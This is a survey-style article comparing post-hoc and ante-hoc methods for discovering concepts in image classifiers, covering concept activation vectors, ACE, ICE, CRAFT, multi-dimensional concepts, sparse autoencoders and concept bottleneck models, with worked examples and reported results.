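# Automatic concept discovery in image classifiers: post-hoc and ante-hoc methods compared

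## What a concept is inside an image classifier

Automatic concept discovery is a family of methods for explaining image classifiers, the programs that assign a photograph to a class such as "zebra" or "police van". The methods look for concepts, which are visual patterns, such as a texture, a wheel or a logo, that a person can use to describe the classifier's decisions. People don't specify these patterns in advance. Post-hoc methods search for concepts in a trained classifier without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ante-hoc methods use the classifier's architecture and training objective to make it learn its concepts during training.

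### From pixels to class scores

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which process an image in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels as numbers, and each later layer takes in the output of the one before. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. ImageNet, the photo collection used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes.

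To look for concepts, it helps to split the network in two at some layer. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h maps an image x to its activations z = h(x) and g maps those activations to scores. The choice of layer determines where to look for concepts, and different layers can yield different ones, but the network itself stays the same.

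The form of z depends on the architecture. In a convolutional network, z is a grid in which each location corresponds to a region of the image and holds one number for each of the layer's channels. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and represents each one with a vector, called a token. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the vision transformer DINOv2 that turns every image into 261 tokens of 768 numbers each, or about 200,000 unlabelled numbers in total. Five of the tokens belong to no patch and serve the image as a whole. DINOv2 also needs an added final layer to classify images.

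### Where the network looks, and what it sees there

The older way to explain a classification is in terms of pixels rather than z. A heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, colours each pixel by its importance for a class score. The simplest kind measures importance by the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel. Other kinds measure how the score changes when parts of the image are perturbed.

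One problem with heatmaps is that some are unreliable. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. They compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. The result applies only to particular methods, and a better one would avoid the problem.

A second problem is that even a perfect heatmap doesn't show what the classifier does with the parts of the image it uses. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, grants that a heatmap can show which parts the classifier leaves out. But the paper prints two heatmaps for one photograph, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues,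 2022) describes a network trained on ImageNet that labelled an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". The heatmap for that decision does not explain the mistake. The paper's concept-based method traced it to two patterns, which Fel, Picard and colleagues interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people who clear snow from a driveway often wear ski pants. The training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers.

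Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from heatmaps what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each relied on the object or the caption. Fifty people studied heatmaps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The heatmaps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and people were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two heatmap methods and three classes. But the caption sat at the bottom of the picture, apart from the object, so participants arguably only had to judge which part of the picture mattered, and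 the heatmaps did little to help them even with that.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues proposed starting from a concept that a person cares about and testing whether the network's activations contain it. For the concept "striped", the analyst collects photographs of striped things (30 images from a search engine sufficed in some of the experiments) and a second set of random photographs. The function h maps each image to a point z in activation space. A linear classifier then learns a vector w and a number β such that w·z + β is positive for the striped images and negative for the random ones. The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary, a hyperplane. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. It is called the *concept activation vector*, or concept direction, and the analyst can use it to measure how a class score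 changes when activations move a little towards "striped".

A weakness of this method is that even a random set of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and reject a concept if its results are inconsistent across runs. They also checked what the vectors had captured by using them to sort new images. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector trained on pictures of "CEO", pinstripes came first. This is both reassuring and a warning, because the vector captures whatever the example images have in common, including things the analyst did not intend. The layer also matters, because linear classifiers could detect colours at every depth of the network, while their accuracy on objects and people rose in the later layers.

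The direction found for a concept depends partly on how it is computed. A linear classifier learns to separate two sets of activations, and the direction that separates them best may not be the direction of the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates this with simulated activations of two numbers each. The concept affects only the first number, so its true direction is the horizontal axis, and all other variation is noise. The classifier's normal tilts away from that axis because tilting cancels some of the noise and so separates the sets better. An alternative vector, the pattern-CAV, recovers the axis exactly. When there are few examples, the classifier's normal also varies with the random seed and the training settings.

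### Why anyone wanted discovery

A supervised concept is one that a person has specified through labelled examples. Supervised concepts are useful in some fields, such as the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, where doctors already have a list of signs to look for. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades this disease and got a result that a doctor could act on. The test suggested that the network gave weight to a sign of more advanced disease when it predicted the mild grade, which fitted its tendency to mistake mild cases for moderate ones.

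Photographs in general come with no such list. Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered for the class "dumbbell", which confirmed what an earlier visualisation of a dumbbell with an arm holding it had suggested. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) made the general objection that the possible concepts are unlimited, each query needs a set of hand-labelled examples, and people may fail to pick the right concepts. Their automatic method, ACE, found that the most important concept for "basketball" in one ImageNet classifier was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They then looked through 50 training images of the class and saw a jersey in 48. An analyst might have thought of jerseys, but would more likely have started with the ball, the hoop and the court. Kim and colleagues had already named identifying concepts automatically as future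 work.

Automatic discovery still requires human effort, but at a later stage. A discovered concept is a vector or a set of image crops, and someone has to examine it and decide what it represents. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that the concept may also be uninterpretable, a risk that does not arise in the same way when a person chooses the concepts.

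### Competing definitions

The definition of a concept matters little when a person collects the examples, because the concept is whatever that person had in mind. It starts to matter once a program collects them, and the literature has several definitions.

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, defines a concept as "a notion that can be described using natural language", with examples that include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Lee and colleagues call this the most common definition in the field and adopt it. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list four kinds of concept. A concept may be an attribute that people have defined, such as a beak, or a cluster of similar samples that the network has learned. It may also be a prototype, meaning a training image or part of one that the network's weights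 explicitly encode, or a piece of a textual description of a class. Kůr and colleagues define a concept as generally as possible, as any function c that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for absent and 1 for present.

A fair test for these definitions is a pattern that networks use but that had no name until researchers unexpectedly found it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in an early layer of the network InceptionV1 that respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Examples include a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background, the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. The next layer uses these neurons mostly to detect the boundaries of objects, and similar neurons appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet at about the same relative depth.

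The pattern is a borderline case under Schwalbe's definition. If a concept must occur in a language, as dictionary entries do, the pattern fails, or at least it failed before 2021. If a concept only has to be describable, the pattern passes, but so does nearly anything, given enough words. It could be a cluster under Poeta and colleagues' definition if similarity is measured by the network's activations, though feathers and a watermark look little alike. It cannot be a prototype, since InceptionV1 has none. It meets Kůr and colleagues' definition because one can rescale a neuron's response to run from 0 to 1, but so does a function that gives every image an arbitrary number. That definition is broad because it is meant for proving theorems, and it does not help distinguish real discoveries from spurious ones.

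Fel and colleagues found a stranger case in DINOv2. They decomposed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, here one of 32,000 entries. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important entries was a concept they call "Elsewhere". For rabbit, it responds in the patches around the animal but not on it. The response vanishes when the rabbit is removed from the picture, so the concept is not a background detector. It can be described as "there is a rabbit, and it is not here", but no ordinary word covers it. The patches that trigger it need not look alike, so a cluster of similar-looking patches would miss it. A single number per image would hardly distinguish it from "rabbit", since both are present in the same pictures. Kůr and colleagues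 address this last problem by separating a concept's representation, which may be a map of responses across the image, from the single number that measures how present the concept is.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that researchers should coin new words for what they find in machines. Their examples come from language models and board games, where top chess grandmasters have learned concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. They concede that a long enough description in existing words may often work, but consider it too clumsy for practical use. Their stronger argument, at least for image classifiers, is that familiar words can mislead. Calling a direction "wheel" invites readers to assume that it behaves like the human concept of a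 wheel, and it may well not.

Concept discovery should not require a concept to have a name, because its appeal is that it can find patterns nobody thought to name. A loose definition fits best, in which a concept is a visual pattern that many images share and that the network represents by a direction, a cluster, a single unit or a prototype. This list may be incomplete. Fel and colleagues hypothesize from the geometry of DINOv2's activations that concepts may be bounded regions of activation space rather than directions that extend without limit.

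### What a good concept has to satisfy

A loose definition lets in a lot of rubbish, so the filtering has to happen elsewhere. Ghorbani and colleagues admitted that a precise definition was hard to give and listed three properties that concepts ought to have:

- *Meaningfulness*: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it.
- *Coherency*: examples of the concept look similar to one another and different from examples of other concepts.
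- *Importance*: the classifier needs the concept to be present in order to predict the class correctly.

They did not claim that the list was complete, and it omits faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation describe what the classifier actually computes. A set of crops can be meaningful and coherent to people without matching anything the classifier computes, a danger that Fel and colleagues stress in *CRAFT*. Before the list was published, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had asked that explanations in general be explicit, faithful and stable, and had built a classifier with its own learned concepts to meet those demands. Poeta and colleagues now report both sets of criteria as what the literature expects of a concept-based explanation.

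These requirements can conflict. The "Elsewhere" concept is important to the classification, so an explanation of DINOv2 that omitted it would be less faithful. But its examples are patches of whatever surrounds a rabbit, and anyone who judged them by visual similarity would probably discard them.

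## Finding concepts after training

Post-hoc methods all search the activations z = h(x) of many images for recurring patterns. They differ mainly in which pieces of an image they put through the network and how they sort the resulting activations.

### ACE step by step

ACE is the method that most of the later ones set out to repair. Ghorbani and colleagues built it to explain one class at a time and ran it on 100 ImageNet classes with the network Inception-V3. For a class such as "police van", the procedure is:

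1. Pick 50 training images of the class at random. Cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, with SLIC, a fast program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The coarse cut tends to catch whole objects, and the finer cuts catch parts and textures. This gives a pool of roughly 7,250 segments.
2. Resize every segment to the input size of the network and fill the space around it with grey.
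3. Run the segments through Inception-V3 and record their activations at a late layer called "mixed_8".
4. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm places 25 centres in activation space, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves every centre to the mean of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
5. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop the clusters that too few images or segments support.
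6. Score the remaining clusters for importance with TCAV, a measure of how the class score responds to a concept direction.

The fourth step assumes that segments close together in a late layer also look alike to people. Ghorbani and colleagues took this assumption from earlier research on networks trained on ImageNet. They chose the layer as a compromise between matching textures and matching objects. They tried three clustering algorithms, and k-means with 25 clusters gave the best results. One of the others typically returned 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge.

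The fifth step is needed because a single photograph with a large lawn can produce dozens of near-identical grass segments, which form a tight cluster although grass has nothing to do with police vans. ACE therefore keeps a cluster only if it meets one of three conditions: its segments come from more than half of the 50 images; it has more than 50 segments, from more than a quarter of the images; or it has more than 100 segments. (These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, because a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments.) Asphalt passes, since nearly every police van stands on it, so the importance score is what has to show that the network doesn't need asphalt to recognise a police van.

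ACE sometimes returns what looks like the same concept several times. In one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high importance. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the clustering split one concept into three. The method provides no way to tell, because the analyst chooses the number of clusters, 25, and uses it for every class.

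### What cutting and resizing distort

In the third step, the network receives a fragment of a photograph, enlarged and perhaps stretched, on a flat grey background. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) note in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that resizing can change a segment's proportions and always removes its scale. Ghorbani and colleagues present it as a success that two car windows ended up in the same cluster although one was twice as big as the other. For a concept like "window" it is, but if a classifier used size to tell a toy car from a real one, ACE could not reveal it.

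Inception-V3 treats the grey value, 117.5, as zero. But the network did not learn from objects cut out and placed on grey, so its activations may partly reflect the outline of the cut or the empty area around it. Ghorbani and colleagues report that resizing works fine in practice, but concede that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes of scale and proportion.

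The segmentation itself is a more basic problem. SLIC works only on pixels, without access to the network, so its segments need not be units that the network uses. For example, the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 respond to places where fine detail meets a smooth surface. SLIC cuts along colour edges, so it will often split this pattern into two segments where the detail meets the smooth surface.

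ACE also loses a lot of information. It drops outlying segments and rare clusters, and it treats all the segments in a cluster as equivalent, however far they lie from the centre. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) objected that an analyst can go from the network to the clusters but not from the clusters back to a prediction, and so cannot measure how much the explanation has lost.

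### One formula for k-means, PCA and NMF

Going back becomes possible once the clustering is written as an approximation of the activations. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, put the earlier methods into one formula. Stack the activations of n images or image pieces into a matrix A, with one row for each and p columns, where p is the number of channels. Then look for two smaller matrices such that

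A ≈ UVᵀ

The k columns of V are the concept directions, and together they form a dictionary. Each row of U holds k coefficients, which state how much of each direction goes into the corresponding activation. The algorithm chooses U and V to minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the true and the approximated activations. Statisticians call this problem dictionary learning. Three familiar algorithms solve it under different constraints:

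- *K-means*, which ACE uses, allows each row of U a single 1 and sets the rest to 0. Every activation is replaced by one cluster centre.
- *Principal component analysis* (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular to one another. Coefficients may be negative.
- *Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) requires every number in U and V to be zero or positive, so an activation is a sum of parts and nothing can cancel.

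A small example shows the difference. Suppose a layer has three channels and an image gives the activation z = (4, 3, 1). The dictionary contains two concept directions, v₁ = (2, 1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 0, 1). If these were k-means centres, the algorithm would pick the nearer one and replace z with (2, 1, 0), which loses the third channel entirely. NMF instead looks for coefficients u₁ and u₂, neither of them negative, that bring u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ as close to z as possible. Because v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular here, it can find each coefficient separately, by dividing the product of z and the direction by the squared length of the direction:

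u₁ = (4·2 + 3·1 + 1·0) / (2² + 1²) = 11/5 = 2.2

u₂ = (4·0 + 3·0 + 1·1) / 1² = 1

The reconstruction is 2.2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 0, 1) = (4.4, 2.2, 1).

Each constraint has a drawback. K-means cannot describe an image piece that contains two concepts. PCA provably gives the smallest possible error for a given number of directions, but it finds directions along which the activations vary, so it may miss a concept that varies little, such as a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog. PCA can also produce reconstructions with negative numbers at a layer that only outputs positive ones, and the rest of the network has never processed such activations. NMF avoids both the single-concept limit and the negative numbers, but its error is somewhat larger than PCA's.

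Fel and colleagues then ran all three on the second-to-last layer of three networks, for ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity | Instability | Shift of the distribution | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
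| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Lower is better in every column except sparsity. Instability is the difference in angle that remains between concept directions extracted from different subsets of the images, after each direction is matched to its closest counterpart in the other run. The last two columns compare the reconstructed activations with the real ones, first as a whole distribution and then point by point.

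The text defines sparsity as the share of coefficients that are *not* zero, but the values in the sparsity column fit the share that are zero. K-means has exactly one nonzero coefficient per row, so with 20 concepts it would score 0.05 under the text's definition, but its printed score is 0.95. PCA uses every direction for every image, so its printed score of 0.00 also fits the share of zeros.

Fel and colleagues conclude in favour of NMF, and the results support it as a compromise. NMF does not have the outright best score in any column, but its error is only 0.03 above that of PCA, which is nearly three times as unstable. The other two networks show the same pattern. An explanation that changes when the analyst swaps some of the photographs is hard to trust, so the extra 0.03 of error seems worth accepting. However, all three methods have a relative error above one half, so the concepts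 leave out a good part of the activations. The comparison also covers only the factorization step. "K-means" in the table means clustering the network's activations, without ACE's segments, grey filling or clean-up.

### ICE and CRAFT

Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, passes whole images through the network instead of segments and uses the grid of activations from a convolutional layer. In a ResNet50, the last such grid usually has 7 by 7 locations with 2,048 channels each, so 100 images give 4,900 rows for the matrix A. ICE factorizes these rows with NMF, separately for each class. Every location in an image has its own coefficient for each concept, so the coefficients form a map of the concept. To illustrate a concept, ICE picks the images with the highest average coefficient and highlights the regions where the coefficient, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is above 0.5.

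ICE is called "invertible" because multiplying its coefficients by the directions gives back approximate activations. Zhang and colleagues fed these to the rest of the network and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a dataset of 200 bird species, using 5 to 50 directions per class. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF was close behind, but the gap widened as the number of directions grew, and k-means was clearly the worst. With 30 or more directions from PCA or NMF, classifying from the reconstructed activations reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%. The researchers still preferred NMF because participants in their user study found its concepts easier to interpret.

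*CRAFT* also uses NMF but returns to using pieces of images. Fel and colleagues collect all the images that the network *assigns* to a class, including those it misclassifies. They take random rectangular crops and enlarge each one to the input size. Modern networks often train on such crops, so the crops are much closer to the training data than cut-outs on a grey background. A crop of a wheel usually also contains some road, which would be a problem for k-means, but NMF can represent the crop as part wheel and part road. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all locations and factorizes the averages. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appear to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

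For a new image, CRAFT keeps the directions fixed and solves only for the coefficients, as in the example with (4, 3, 1). Averaging has already erased the locations, so Fel and colleagues recover a map by calculating how each coefficient would change with each pixel. This requires implicit differentiation because the coefficients are the solution of a minimisation problem rather than the output of a simple formula. Any of the usual heatmap methods can then show where a concept is.

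CRAFT also adds recursion. The layers near a classifier's output group images of the same class together to separate them from other classes, which can blend distinct concepts. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficient for it and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, which the analyst can split again. Recursion partly relieves the analyst of choosing a layer in advance, but someone still has to decide which concepts to split.

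One argument for CRAFT over ICE is doubtful. Fel and colleagues write that ICE finds localized concepts, so that grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top count as different concepts. But ICE puts the activations from all locations into one matrix and learns a single set of directions for them, without using the location of each row. If ICE does separate the two, it must be because the network's activations for grass differ between top and bottom. Such differences can occur. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, clustered the tokens of a vision transformer and found the upper and lower flowers of one photograph in different clusters. A method that averages away such a split loses information about the network.

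### Concepts with more than one dimension

ACE, ICE and CRAFT all represent a concept as a single vector. Vielhaben and colleagues place this on a scale of increasingly flexible definitions. The strictest equates a concept with one channel of the network. A looser one allows any set of perpendicular directions, as in PCA, and a still looser one does not require the directions to be perpendicular. Their own method, MCD, goes further and lets a concept be a subspace, such as a plane spanned by two directions. For example, a wheel looks different depending on the angle, the light and the make of the car, so its activations may spread over a plane instead of lying along one direction.

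Like ICE, MCD starts from the activations at single locations of whole images. It then proceeds in three stages, the first of which is *sparse subspace clustering*. For each activation, the algorithm searches for a combination of as few other activations as possible that reproduces it. Vectors in the same plane can be written as combinations of just a few of one another, so each activation's combination consists mostly of activations from its own subspace. A second algorithm then clusters the activations based on which ones appear in each other's combinations. Unlike in k-means, two activations can therefore share a cluster without being close together.

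In the second stage, MCD runs PCA within each cluster to find the directions that span it, and estimates how many directions the cluster needs. Finally, it collects everything that no concept covers into a remainder, which is perpendicular to all the concepts. Any activation then splits in exactly one way:

z = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k + z_rest

Here z₁ is the part that lies in the first concept's subspace, and its length measures how strongly the concept is present at that location. The remainder contains whatever the concepts miss, so nothing is lost. Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until these cover a chosen share (half in their main experiments) of what the final layer uses for the class. For a ResNet50's "police van" class, they interpreted the five resulting concepts as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The remainder mostly covered the background.

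The MCD paper argues that multi-dimensional concepts make explanations more concise, because MCD needs significantly fewer concepts than one-dimensional methods to reach the same coverage. This comparison slightly favors MCD because it counts concepts rather than dimensions, and a five-dimensional concept naturally covers more than a single direction. A multi-dimensional concept is also harder to interpret, because the length of a vector in its subspace does not show which of many possible vectors is present.

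Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept MCD's subspaces but found its concept maps blocky and ambiguous, because a coarse grid of activations doesn't follow the outlines of objects. Their version, HU-MCD, goes back to using segments. It segments 400 images per class with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on segmentation masks from human annotators, and keeps every mask that covers at least 1% of its image. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image, instead of a fixed 25.

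HU-MCD also replaces the grey filling. It passes the image and its mask through the network together and, after each layer, keeps only the values that depend on the unmasked part. The convolutional network then behaves roughly as if its input had the shape of the segment. However, a convolution at the border of a tyre needs some pixels from outside it. An existing version of the technique fills the border with averages of neighbouring pixels, but when the mask follows the tyre's outline so closely, this could erase its shape. Grobrügge and colleagues instead start masking after the first layer, which processes the full image and so gives the network a narrow strip of context around each segment. If a mask covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it so that a background segment doesn't show the outline of the missing object. They call the strategy pragmatic but not flawless.

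HU-MCD addresses the problem with grey filling but not the one with segmentation. Its segments come from a second network that learned what people regard as an object, and they may not match anything in the classifier. Boubekki and colleagues make this objection to segment-based methods in general, and add that masked image pieces are probably unfamiliar input at every depth of the network. Their alternative, NAVE, uses no segmenter. To combine the sharp edges from early layers with the meaning from late ones, it enlarges the activation grids of several layers to the same size, joins the values at each location, and clusters the locations with k-means.

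Boubekki and colleagues tested how much information such concepts carry by training a separate classifier to predict the labels from the concepts alone. On STL-10, a dataset with ten classes, it reached 89.5% accuracy with NAVE's concepts from the last two blocks of a ResNet50, 88.6% with CRAFT's, and 10.4% with those of CONE-SHAP, a method that relies on SLIC segments. The ResNet50 itself reached 87.6%. The 10.4% is close to guessing, and may have more to do with how they encoded CONE-SHAP's concepts than with the use of segments. And because the new classifier learns from the true labels, it can be more accurate than the network without showing what the network does. The experiment is good evidence that clustering activations preserves a lot of information, but weaker evidence against segmentation.

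The disagreement is partly about purpose. People recognise a concept more easily when its examples are whole, cleanly cut-out objects, as HU-MCD's segments are. An analyst who suspects that the classifier uses something other than whole objects should prefer a method that takes its regions from the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods work with a short list of concepts, usually for one class at a time. Running ACE on every ImageNet class would produce up to 25,000 clusters, with separate, unlinked clusters for the wheels of police vans, ambulances and dozens of other classes. K-means and NMF can also be run once on all the classes together, and MCD explicitly allows this. But 25 directions cannot cover everything in ImageNet, so a shared dictionary has to be much larger, and it needs a way to describe each image using only a few concepts.

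Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are built for this. Researchers first developed them for large language models, and Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, describe them as a widely used way to analyse large pretrained models, including vision models. In the notation of the formula A ≈ UVᵀ, an SAE calculates

u = ReLU(W(z − b)) and ẑ = Vu + b

The encoder W turns an activation z into a list of coefficients u, and the function ReLU sets all the negative ones to zero. The decoder V is the dictionary, with one concept direction per column, and b is a constant offset. The output ẑ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, V and b on millions of activations to minimise the loss

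‖z − ẑ‖² + λ·(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The dictionary has more entries than z has channels (m > p), whereas ICE and CRAFT use far fewer directions than channels. A common argument for a large dictionary is that networks store more concepts than they have channels, so a single channel takes part in several unrelated concepts. A large dictionary gives each concept its own entry.

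The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that ought to be large. *TopK* SAEs omit this penalty and minimise the reconstruction error alone. They keep the K largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero. With K = 64 and a dictionary of 16,384 entries, each activation uses 0.4% of the dictionary. *Matryoshka* SAEs are trained to reconstruct each activation several times, using a different number of entries from the start of the dictionary each time. This pushes general concepts to the front and specialised ones to the back.

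Kůr and colleagues describe discovery methods in general as a pair of functions, an encoder from activations to concepts and a decoder back to activations. An SAE's decoder is the same kind of dictionary that NMF learns, but its encoder is new. ICE and CRAFT solve a small minimisation problem for every new image, whereas an SAE's trained encoder produces the coefficients in one step, which is fast enough to make dictionaries of this size practical.

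### Rediscovering known classes

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE finds concepts that people have already named, without access to the names. They trained SAEs on the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, using 100 million patches from ImageNet photographs. They then used ADE20K, a dataset in which people have marked the regions that belong to classes such as "person" or "toilet". For each class, they looked for the single dictionary entry whose activation best predicted the marked patches. They used the labels only to pick these entries, not to learn the dictionary.

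| Method | Entries used per patch | Reconstruction error | Average precision | Classes recovered | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 0.508 | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.288 | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 0.298 | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| SAE | 379 | 0.166 | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| SAE, Matryoshka and TopK | 64 | 0.207 | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

Average precision is high if the patches that activate an entry most are those of the class, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the mean over all classes. A class counts as recovered if its best entry has an average precision of at least 0.3. Semi-NMF is a variant of NMF in which only the coefficients have to be non-negative.

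The plain SAE recovered more than three times as many classes as PCA or semi-NMF, and the version that combines Matryoshka training with TopK recovered more than seven times as many. Having more entries to choose from may explain part of the lead, but it can't explain all of it, because k-means also had 16,384 clusters and came last, with a cluster that responded to roads as its best match for "person".

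Beattie and colleagues write that SAEs also did better on purity, the share of an entry's 16 strongest patches that belong to one class, but k-means scored highest in their table. The measure favors k-means because a small, tight cluster can be perfectly pure while missing nearly all the patches of its class.

Low reconstruction error did not reliably indicate useful concepts. When Beattie and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with another network, Perception Encoder, the error fell to 0.120, but the SAE recovered only 9.2% of the classes. The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. Neither network is a classifier, however. Any classifier built on DINOv3 has access to the concepts an SAE finds there, but may not use them.

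In the same study, the SAE was tested on photographs of fish and found body parts that cover many patches more reliably than rare ones, so small details may need more data or targeted sampling. On butterflies, the task was to find the markings that distinguish species that mimic each other, and layer 22 of the network separated the species better than layer 24, the last one. In *A Holistic Approach*, by contrast, Fel and colleagues had found the last layer of a ResNet50 best for k-means, PCA and NMF. Their criteria were mostly properties of the reconstruction, however, and an earlier layer may well be better for fine visual distinctions.

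### Larger dictionaries and repeated runs

A larger dictionary can contain more concepts, but its entries may not each match one whole concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes several known failures. In *feature splitting*, one concept splits into several entries, as when "striped belly" becomes one entry for stripes and another for the belly. In *feature absorption*, a general entry stops responding in certain cases because a specialised entry responds instead. Concepts that usually occur together can also merge into one entry.

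To find out how dictionary size affects this, Klotz and colleagues first matched each human-labelled concept, such as a striped belly, to a small group of entries. They then created pairs of images that differed only in that attribute and checked whether the matched entries switched on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the change. Part of the better match is an artefact, because with more entries, some are more likely to match a label by chance. Even an untrained SAE with random weights matches better when it is larger, so Klotz and colleagues subtract its score to correct for this. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

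SAEs can also give inconsistent results. Two SAEs trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries, so some entries may reflect the SAE's training rather than the network under study. Choi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the encoder. They generated artificial activations from a known dictionary, trained SAEs on them, and then recalculated the coefficients by solving the minimisation problem separately for each activation, with the learned dictionary fixed. For a standard SAE with about 3,000 entries, the correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.83 to 0.98, which shows that the learned dictionary was nearly right but the encoder's single pass had estimated the coefficients poorly. With larger dictionaries, the standard methods often failed to learn the right directions, and recalculating the coefficients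 then helped little.

The proposed remedy, ConSDL, removes the encoder and solves for the coefficients of every activation throughout training, much as CRAFT does for each new image. It then readjusts the non-zero coefficients without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage it causes, and discourages dictionary entries that are active together from becoming too similar. On real activations from vision and language models, the dictionaries from different seeds agreed 17.6% better than the average of six kinds of SAE, and the coefficients 35.9% better. On artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more across seeds also tended to be closer to the true one, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement between runs is therefore worth checking, although a method with a consistent bias would produce similar but wrong results in every run.

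## Learning concepts during training

The oldest way to make a classifier learn concepts during training is to give it labels for every concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized a layer of an ordinary classifier f(x) = g(h(x)) so that h(x) has exactly one score per concept, and g predicts the class from those scores alone. For CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 labelled attributes as concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Training h and g separately on the true labels gave 76.0% accuracy, and training g on h's predictions gave 75.7%. Training both at once on a weighted sum of class error and concept error gave 80.1%, against 82.5% for an unconstrained network. Joint training adjusts the concept scores to suit the classes, which improves accuracy but can also make the scores encode information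 unrelated to their labels, a problem called concept leakage.

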